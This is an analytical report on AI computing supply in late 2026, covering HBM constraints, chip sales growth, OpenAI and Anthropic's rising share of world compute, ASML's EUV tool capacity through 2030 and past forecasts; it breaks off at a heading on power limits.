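HBM supply probably still limited production of most AI chips in late 2026. Suppliers' figures for unmet demand are inconclusive, because each measures something different and customers may ask for more than they need. The switch to eight-layer stacks is stronger evidence, because a designer gains little from spreading its memory over more chips unless it expects to have the logic and packaging for them. But HBM may be only slightly scarcer than the other parts. Memory makers and TSMC are both opening new fabs in 2027 and 2028, and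 if HBM output grows faster than 3-nanometre wafer output, the wafers are likely to become the next limit.

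## How fast is AI computing capacity growing, and can the leading developers keep outpacing it?

The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster by using a larger combined share of the world's total, about 18% at the end of 2025, up from about 12% a year earlier. If their share keeps growing at about this pace, they will use most of the world's AI compute by around 2029, and after that they can't outpace chip production for much longer.

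### Why published growth rates differ

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026, reports that quarterly sales double every nine months, which is growth of 2.5-fold a year. Sales grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data, the Nvidia and Google chips sold in the first quarter of 2023 provided about 117,000 H100e, and those sold in the first quarter of 2024 provided 693,000.

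In January 2026, Epoch AI had put growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It had fitted a single growth rate to all quarterly sales since 2022, so the surge in 2023 pulled the average up. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives nearly the same result:

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The January figure may also be too high because the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal, but its own table implies that these three companies supplied about a quarter of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. If their share had been the same in earlier years, leaving them out would have raised the estimate from about 3.0 to 3.3. The 2.5 figure is a better estimate of the current pace.

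Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but Epoch AI could not rule out chance or a lull between chip generations as explanations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chip by the end of July 2026. A Rubin has about 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a B300 with the same 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the switch could sharply increase the total computing power Nvidia sells even while memory limits the number of chips. Google's chips have already brought a similar increase. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are faster.

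The stock of compute grows at a different rate from sales:

Growth in stock = 1 + (compute added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. Working backwards from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives the figures below. The last row shows the result if additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026.

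| Year | Added, million H100e | Stock at year-end, million H100e | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3-fold |
| 2026 (illustration) | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |

After the surge of 2023, each year's additions were very large compared with the stock of older chips, so the stock grew faster than sales. The two growth rates converge if sales keep growing steadily. Epoch AI's latest figure fits this pattern, with the stock growing 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That is also close to the rate before the surge. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the stock of Nvidia compute had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

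### Why capacity to run AI agents grew faster

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Both figures count the same chips, but they differ because some generations of chip run agents better than others.

A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a record of the work so far, which can get very long when an agent has been running for hours. The chip's speed at this job therefore depends heavily on its memory and its connections to other chips, but H100e measures only arithmetic. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but 3.6 times the memory, so it can hold more agents' records and serve more agents at once.

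The two growth rates show roughly how much better the new chips are at running agents. Suppose the stock was 100 H100e at the start of the year and provided 100 units of agent capacity. By the end of the year, it was 260 H100e and provided 460 units. If the old chips still provided 100 units, the additional 160 H100e provided 360, or 2.25 each. New chips therefore provided more than twice as much agent capacity as old chips with the same 8-bit speed.

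This gap will probably narrow as newer chips make up more of the stock. Rubin could narrow it further, because its arithmetic speed has increased much more than its memory, although the memory is also faster. Even the recent growth may not have met demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

### How much growth comes from spending, and how much from better chips?

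Compute grows when buyers spend more on chips and when each dollar buys more performance:

Growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Hyperscaler capex has been growing by about 70% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying the two gives almost exactly the observed growth in compute:

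1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

On this split, higher spending accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth, and more compute per dollar accounts for the rest. The close match is partly luck, because capex includes buildings, power equipment and non-AI servers, whereas the 49% is based on chip prices alone. The 49% is also an average with a 90% range of 36–66%, which would put growth in compute between 2.3-fold and 2.8-fold. In May, Josh You instead used a historical figure of about 30% a year, which gives 2.2-fold.

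The two estimates also measure performance differently. For performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold in large racks, equals nearly four H100s because it is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. H100e is based on 8-bit speed, so the GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100s.

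Epoch AI also publishes estimates of chip spending, which correspond more closely to chip performance than capex does. The quarterly figures add up to the following totals, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips, $ billion | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
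| 2025 | 196 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

The growth in 2024 is somewhat overstated because data for some designers start that year. Even so, it came mainly from higher spending, while improved performance per dollar contributed more in 2025. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, when most buyers were still getting H100s. It then grew at a rate of about 2x a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The average of 49% a year is therefore a poor guide to any single year.

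Performance per dollar has also grown by 49% a year over the longer term. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold increase in performance per dollar over nine years.

Some of the improvement in performance per dollar may reflect profit margins more than engineering. Epoch AI prices Google's TPU v6e at what Google pays its suppliers, but prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia, including its large margin. On that basis, the TPU provides almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for a GB300. When buyers switch from Nvidia's chips to TPUs, average performance per dollar improves even if the chips are no better.

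The estimates stop at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. Vanguard's figures imply that hyperscaler capex is growing by 87% in 2026. If the compute sold is still growing 2.5-fold, each dollar of capex is buying only about a third more compute than in 2025. Higher memory prices and spending on deposits and construction for later years could each explain part of that slowdown.

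### Why the leading developers could run out of room

In May 2026 Josh You argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that the leading developers had been growing faster than the chip industry and could keep doing so only while other companies still held much of the world's compute.

By one estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but their frontier AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, probably used about half of that share. The five best-supplied developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, among other uses.

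A developer in this position can grow faster than chip production by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. You illustrated what happens if two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and keep up that difference:

Share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The leading developers' share rises to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five, doubling about every two and a half years. It would reach 112% after six, which is impossible, so before then either their growth has to slow or chip production has to speed up.

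If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, developers that could no longer take a larger share of it would slow from fourfold growth to about 2.5-fold. Over three years, their compute would grow about 16-fold instead of 64-fold. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its output each year. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, spending on chips would have to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49). In You's view, that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

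Cloud companies have already promised much of the remaining compute to other customers in long-term contracts. A leading developer can buy out those customers or outbid them for new capacity, but this may be slow and expensive.

### Do newer estimates support the argument?

You called the May estimates tentative. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave more detailed estimates for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) added figures for the end of 2024. The table gives the central estimates in millions of H100e, with 90% ranges for 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

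| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.0-fold |
| Total | 1.47 | 6.13 | 4.2-fold |

If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, the world had about 5 million H100e running at the end of 2024 and 16 million, or 3.2 times as many, at the end of 2025. The five developers' share therefore rose from about 29% to 38%. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share grew by about half, from 12% to 18%, which is faster than in You's illustration.

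The five developers together use 38% of the world's AI computing capacity, so they have less room to increase their share than the top two alone. If all five kept growing a third faster than the world's capacity, they would be using all of it in about three and a half years.

The growth rates are less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI's main estimate for OpenAI is based on the power capacity the company disclosed, which was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives almost the same compute for the end of 2025 but about 0.51 million H100e for the end of 2024. On that estimate, OpenAI's compute would have grown 3.2-fold in 2025, no faster than the world's. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because it needs fewer assumptions.

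The evidence on Anthropic is also mixed. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips, which are cheaper. Epoch AI allows for a larger error in the capacity figure because OpenAI was describing a competitor.

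### How uncertain are the shares?

Nobody has good data on how long chips take to go into service. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. The wait after a recorded sale can be longer, because Nvidia often records the sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, before the cloud company receives them. Problems with a new product can add months, as when overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems in early 2025.

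If the delay was two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. The five developers would have had about 5.6 million of these, or 47%, using the low end of Epoch AI's estimates for how many of Google's and Meta's own chips were in service. Their earlier total of 6.13 million would give them 51%, but that is too high because a longer delay also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running.

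An average delay can also be misleading when some chips go into service much sooner than others. Suppose two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and buyers install the rest immediately. If cumulative sales rise from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e over a year, about 11 million are running at the end. If every chip took a year to install, only 6.7 million would be running.

Google and Meta make the estimates less certain because they don't say how much compute their AI divisions use. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. That half includes businesses' use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's own model, so part of it counts as DeepMind's compute. Epoch AI's central assumptions are that DeepMind uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

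3.4 million H100e × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Each percentage could be far off, with a plausible range of 20–61% for the cloud half and 40–81% for the other half. Google's accounts can be used as a rough check. In 2025 Google spent almost $17 billion in a category that is mostly shared AI research, about 90% as much as OpenAI spent on research and development. It is therefore plausible that DeepMind's compute was similar to OpenAI's, but the category also includes salaries and some legal and philanthropic costs.

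Meta divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and target advertisements. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs used about 52% of Meta's chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 33–81%. In early 2025, Meta said that its core business would take most of that year's capex. It then spent heavily on hiring for Superintelligence Labs and promised the new division "industry-leading levels of compute", so the split may have changed quickly.

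Even if both divisions were at the top of their ranges, the five developers would have used about 7.7 million H100e, or 48% of the world total with a one-quarter delay. If both were at the bottom, they would have used 32%. So You's claim that they used less than half is probably right, though it could be wrong if delays were long and the divisions' shares were high.

Another source of error is the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI leaves it out because OpenAI did not pay for it and counted only 20% of the resulting revenue as its own. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 0.4 million H100e. Anthropic's total includes the compute that its cloud partners use to run its models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for it.

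### Have OpenAI and Anthropic kept gaining in 2026?

Spending suggests that the leading developers have been outpacing the growth in AI computing capacity. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

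Revenue is helping to pay for this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, growing about as fast as the company's spending on compute.

If the price of compute stayed the same, OpenAI's compute would grow threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, compared with 2.6-fold for the world. Their combined share would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 24% after one year, 32% after two and 86% after five, with Anthropic accounting for most of the increase. This is almost the same path as in You's illustration, even though he assumed faster growth for both OpenAI and the world.

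The result is very sensitive to price. If the two companies paid 30% more per unit of compute than a year earlier, their spending would buy only about 2.6 times as much compute, and their combined share would not rise. GPU rental prices did rise by about 30% in early 2026, but developers rent most of their chips under long contracts, and newer chips provide more compute for the money. In May, You cited other analysts' forecasts that each company would reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and calculated that this would mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier, which would raise their share considerably.

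Some of Anthropic's gains have come from other leading developers. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal increased Anthropic's share of world compute but left the five developers' combined share unchanged.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the two companies' share to rise even faster. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, he estimated that they were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40–50% of what is added in 2027. A share of new chips isn't the same as a share of the stock, but it is possible to convert one into the other:

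New share of stock = (old share + share of additions × (*g* − 1)) ÷ *g*

Here *g* is the factor by which the world's stock of compute grows each year. If *g* is 2.6 and the two companies start with 18% of the stock, Patel's figures give them about 25% at the end of 2026 and 37% at the end of 2027. To pass half by the end of 2028, they would need well over half of the compute added that year. Their share would reach about 61% if they took 75% of the new compute, and 45% if they took half.

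Patel thinks the two leading developers can outbid other buyers because they earn much more revenue from each megawatt than it costs to rent, but he was less confident about 2028. He said they would have to pay far more than current prices to get 70–80% of new compute, and that Google, Meta and Amazon might not want to sell that much. He also pointed out that both companies were holding back their strongest models for safety reasons, which limits the revenue they can use to bid for chips.

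## How many AI chips could be made in 2030?

ASML's EUV tools could print enough silicon in 2030 for about 200 gigawatts of AI chips if they were used for nothing else. But they are also needed to make chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers, so the practical limit is probably between 50 and 180 gigawatts. The AI chips sold in 2025 need a little under 20 gigawatts. Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have so far been close to or below the actual supply of AI chips.

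### From EUV tools to gigawatts

The 200-gigawatt figure comes from a calculation Dylan Patel made in March 2026. He expects EUV tools to become the binding constraint on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. Builders can finish a data centre in under a year and a fab in two to three years, but only ASML makes EUV tools, and it cannot raise its output quickly.

By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each wafer goes through an EUV tool several times, and each pass exposes the whole wafer once. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 patterned layers, of which 20 need EUV:

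EUV passes for 3-nanometre wafers = 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million

The 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five passes for each of them. Patel assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

Passes per tool per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

Tools needed for one gigawatt a year = 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds up to 3.5 EUV tools for each gigawatt of AI chips made per year. Chipmakers had 250–300 of these tools in March, and Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, with annual additions rising to 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

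Sales in 2025 offer a rough check on the method. Enverus, an energy research firm, estimates that AI chips used 20–25% of the world's EUV passes that year. With 250–300 tools, Patel's figures would give 15–22 gigawatts of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. About two-thirds of their compute came from chips sold in 2025. Newer chips use less electricity for the same work, so that year's chips probably needed a little under 20 gigawatts. The two results agree, although most of the chips sold in 2025 used an older process than Rubin.

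Adding 200 gigawatts a year would cost about $10 trillion, at about $50 billion per gigawatt. That is about 14 times what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, so 200 gigawatts is an upper limit rather than a forecast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That pace would be about a quarter of the upper limit and would cost about $2.6 trillion a year.

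### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and rounds the results to the nearest five gigawatts.

| Change to Patel's calculation | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| AI gets half of EUV capacity | 100 |
| AI gets 30% of EUV capacity | 60 |
| Only tools delivered by the end of 2029 count (about 600) | 170 |
| ASML delivers 65 tools in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 | 215 |
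| ASML's deliveries keep growing 30% a year until 2030 | 245 |
| Tools average 100 wafers an hour | 265 |
| Each gigawatt needs a third more EUV passes | 150 |

The number of AI chips that could be made in 2030 depends most on AI's share of EUV tools. Enverus expects this share to reach only about 30% by then, with most of AI's growth coming from new tools rather than capacity taken from other products. The share could go much higher, since Nvidia alone may take more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers by 2027. But chipmakers also use EUV tools to make phone processors, ordinary DRAM and the general-purpose processors that data centres need, so they are unlikely to devote all of the tools to AI chips.

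Delivery and production delays lower the limit somewhat. Patel counts every tool delivered by the end of 2030, but a tool that arrives that year adds little to that year's chip sales. Engineers need months to reassemble and test it, and a finished wafer takes about ten more weeks to become a chip on sale.

Patel left out improvements in tool speed to keep the calculation simple. Faster tools could raise the limit considerably, since ASML is working to increase the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000. But newer chips need more EUV passes. ASML's customers are using EUV for more layers of DRAM, where one EUV exposure can replace several on an older machine. If speed and passes both rose by a third, the two changes would cancel out.

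The number of logic wafers per gigawatt is another weak point in the estimate. Nvidia's planning figure is 400,000 Rubins per gigawatt, each with two large dies, so a gigawatt needs 800,000 working dies. If each wafer holds 60 dies, of which 50–85% work, that takes 16,000–27,000 wafers. The rest of Patel's 55,000 would have to go into other parts of the system, such as general-purpose processors and networking chips, most of which Nvidia is also moving to 3 nanometres. If the true total is 35,000, a gigawatt needs 1.6 million passes and the limit rises to about 250 gigawatts.

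The range of 50–180 gigawatts combines several of these changes. Both ends leave out tools delivered in 2030. The low end assumes 600 tools running at Patel's speed, with 30% of their capacity going to AI. The high end assumes that ASML's deliveries grow 30% a year, which gives about 680 tools by the end of 2029. It also assumes that tools average 100 wafers an hour and that 70% of their capacity goes to AI.

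### How much compute would that be?

A gigawatt will provide more compute in 2030 than it does now. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of AI supercomputers per watt grew 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because chips became more efficient. A gigawatt of Rubin chips provides 2.3 million H100e at Foxconn's density or 3.5 million at Nvidia's. Patel expects Rubin to reach very high volume in 2027, and three more years of improvement at that rate would bring a gigawatt to 5.5 to 8.4 million H100e by 2030.

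With 30% of EUV capacity, or 60 gigawatts, AI chip designers could sell 330–505 million H100e in 2030, up from about 13 million in 2025. Sales would grow by an average of 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year, slower than the recent 2.5-fold.

Keeping up 2.5-fold growth would be much harder:

Compute sold in 2030 = 13.3 million × 2.5⁵ ≈ 1.3 billion H100e

That would need 155–235 gigawatts of chips, which is at least three-quarters of Patel's limit and could exceed it. A year later, the industry would need almost twice as many gigawatts. So the current growth rate probably can't last much beyond 2030 unless EUV output or chip efficiency improves faster than these figures assume.

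This estimate assumes that efficiency gains require no extra silicon. But one way to save electricity is to spread the same work over more silicon and run it more slowly, which uses more wafers per gigawatt. That would help a company short of power but not one short of EUV tools.

### How many tools can ASML build?

ASML shipped 48 EUV tools in 2025. *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (vasudev-gm, 2026) reported that in April 2026 ASML planned to ship more than 60 that year and about 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) put the 2026 figure at about 65, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Those increases would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. These figures cover standard, low-NA tools. ASML also makes a few high-NA tools, which print finer patterns and which Intel has begun to use in production.

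In March, Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would get ASML to only a little over 100 tools a year by 2030. Four months later, ASML was considering that level for 2028.

Counting tools also understates the growth in capacity. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that 30% more tools in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, because ASML will ship only its newer, faster models. The average new tool would then handle about 12% more wafers. ASML also sells upgrades for tools that chipmakers already own, many of them software that can be installed without stopping the machine for long. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter.

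ASML found this extra capacity inside its existing buildings. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, the company is shortening its tests, converting research space to production and helping suppliers remove bottlenecks. It can make each of these changes only once, so growth after 2028 will probably depend more on new buildings. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

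In July, Dassen described 85 tools as a balance between what customers wanted in 2027 and what ASML and its suppliers could deliver. By October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to increase supply further, especially from 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist points out that interest in a future order does not guarantee a sale, and customers can still change their forecasts.

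The shortage already affects TSMC. In July an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that TSMC would get 38 of 88 EUV tools in 2027, though it wanted about 45 (LaPedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). Memory makers are competing for the same machines, and Euronext reported that ASML's plans also allow for Elon Musk's Terafab. A new chipmaker doesn't add to the world's EUV capacity if it gets tools that TSMC would otherwise have bought.

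### Why ASML and Zeiss can't expand faster

An EUV tool has four main parts, and each depends on its own chain of specialised suppliers. Patel puts the total at more than 10,000 suppliers.

The light source, made by ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one with a laser three times. The first two pulses shape the tin, and the third makes it give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors then guide the light to the patterned mask and on to the wafer. The mask and the wafer sit on separate platforms that move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity and stopping and starting dozens of times for each wafer. Each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometres, so the error from each part has to be even smaller.

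The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. Each consists of many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in a layer or in the mirror's curve can ruin it. At Patel's figure of about 18 mirrors per tool, making 65 tools a year takes around 1,200 mirrors, and making 110 takes almost 2,000. That is too few for ordinary mass production but a lot for highly skilled manual work. Patel thinks Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people doing this work, and new staff take a long time to train. Zeiss's output also affects which tools ASML can sell. ASML is about to stop making one older EUV model because it will have run out of optics for it.

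After building a tool, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, puts it back together and tests it again. Faster production therefore also requires more installation teams.

Caution among suppliers also slows expansion. Patel argues that each company in the chain expects a little less AI demand than its customer does. If a developer wants 100 units of compute and each of four successive suppliers plans for 90% of its customer's order, the last one prepares for only 66. ASML and Zeiss, near the end of this chain, must also commit money well before delivery, and chipmakers may cut their plans or governments may restrict exports in the meantime.

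Higher prices would do little to speed up production of ASML's tools. They would encourage ASML's suppliers to invest, but the suppliers would still need years to train people and build equipment. Chipmakers could afford to pay ASML several times as much. The 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion. If they last ten years, they add about $120 million to the cost of each gigawatt, or 0.24% of the $50 billion for the data centre. ASML will start raising prices in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*.

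China is developing its own EUV machines. Patel expects it to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them, because ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production.

### Could older fabs fill the gap?

Chipmakers can produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese companies already do this. ASML planned to ship about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines in 2026 and to increase that by 30% in 2027.

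The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested using 7-nanometre fabs to make AI chips if EUV tools ran short. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could copy on the older process. Patel wondered whether older fabs might add another 50–100 gigawatts.

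Dylan Patel replied that this comparison makes old chips look better than they are. Nvidia now designs its chips mainly for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so comparing 16-bit speeds misses much of the improvement. Large models also run on many chips at once. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has split one across 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, around one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller or weaker chips have to send more of their data over the slower connections.

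Patel compared Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, with its Blackwell chips. On two large Chinese models, Blackwell was about 20 times as fast when each user received 100 tokens a second, although its arithmetic speed was only two to three times as high. Both generations use the same family of manufacturing processes, and Nvidia got the gain from better design and networking. Some of that gain should also be possible at 7 nanometres, and Huawei has already made up for weaker manufacturing by joining two dies in one package. Patel accepts this, but notes that most of the same methods also work on 3-nanometre chips, which would stay ahead.

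There are also too few 7-nanometre wafers. The host guessed that the world could make about 150,000 a month, or 1.8 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for 33 gigawatts, even if no other product used them. If each chip did half the work of a modern one, those 33 gigawatts would provide as much compute as about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

Memory further limits the benefit of using 7-nanometre chips. In Patel's calculation, DRAM and the 5-nanometre parts account for about 0.9 million of the 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt, and 7-nanometre logic wouldn't reduce that. If a gigawatt of 7-nanometre chips needed the same memory and provided half the compute, matching a gigawatt of Rubins would take two gigawatts and 1.8 million passes, only 10% fewer.

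A 7-nanometre chip with less memory could still be useful for small models, and buyers might accept the extra cost if compute became valuable enough. For now, chipmakers are instead moving production to newer processes. TSMC is converting some of its 28-nanometre production to 3 nanometres, according to LaPedus.

### How earlier forecasts have done

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., August 2024) examined whether the compute used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered power, chips, data and the delays within a training run, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that the paper forecast that chipmakers would produce 100 million H100 equivalents for AI training by 2030, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on production. That would be enough for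 a larger run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations if chips were the only constraint.

That forecast now looks cautious. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027. The 2024 forecast covered only chips for training, so it isn't directly comparable with this total. But even if only a quarter of all compute went to training, that quarter would reach 100 million H100e in 2029. The forecast has so far been right about the main limits. Packaging was the tightest until early 2025, and HBM has been since then.

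*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years, came with a separate forecast of chip supply. That forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted in April 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027. The table compares its predictions with Epoch AI's estimates, in millions of H100e. The figures for 2026 and 2027 in the last column assume that sales grow 2.5-fold a year.

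| End of year | Dean's figure | Epoch AI's estimate or current trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 |
| 2027 | 100 | 136 |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was close. It was 10% below the number of H100e sold and slightly above the 16 million that were running, assuming chips take a quarter to install. The actual total would be somewhat higher in Dean's units, which give more weight to new chips' speed with 4-bit numbers.

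Dean was less accurate about what the chips would need. The forecast put their power demand at 15 gigawatts in 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate. It also put AI data-centre spending at $600 billion in 2026. The four largest hyperscalers alone now plan to spend $720–740 billion, though not all of that is for AI. Wafers for 3-nanometre chips were scarce by 2026, although Dean had thought a shortage of logic wafers very unlikely before 2028 because AI chips used so few of them.

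Dean expected wafers to become a problem after 2027, slowing growth in the total area of AI chips produced from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Computing power per unit of area would keep growing 1.35-fold a year. At those rates, annual production would rise from the 60 million H100e that Dean expected in 2027 to about 290 million in 2030, or to about 400 million if production in 2027 instead reached the 83 million implied by the current trend.

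A newer forecast gives a similar result once chip power is converted to data centre power. In June 2026 Enverus forecast that AI chip production would reach 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18–35. Enverus probably counts only the electricity used by the chips, because it put 2023 production at 1.2 gigawatts. That is about what 1.7 million H100s draw by themselves, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had around 1.8 million H100e at the end of that year. A whole site draws two to 2.5 times as much as its chips, so 25 gigawatts of chips would fill data centres drawing 50–62 gigawatts. This is close to the 60 gigawatts in Patel's calculation when AI gets 30% of EUV capacity, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the 30% share also comes from Enverus.

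These estimates put sales in 2030 at roughly 300–500 million H100e, far below the 1.3 billion that the current growth rate would produce. They could again be too low, especially if ASML finds more capacity for 2028 and 2029. ASML plans to publish its next long-term outlook on 10 June 2027.

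## Will electricity or money run short before chips do?

Chips were probably still the tighter limit on AI computing in late 2026, but power was nearly as tight in the United States. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of electricity by 2028, about a third of what developers need. Money is a more distant limit because the largest companies can still raise it easily, but keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require spending roughly a fifth of world output by 2030.

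### Why power may be the tighter limit

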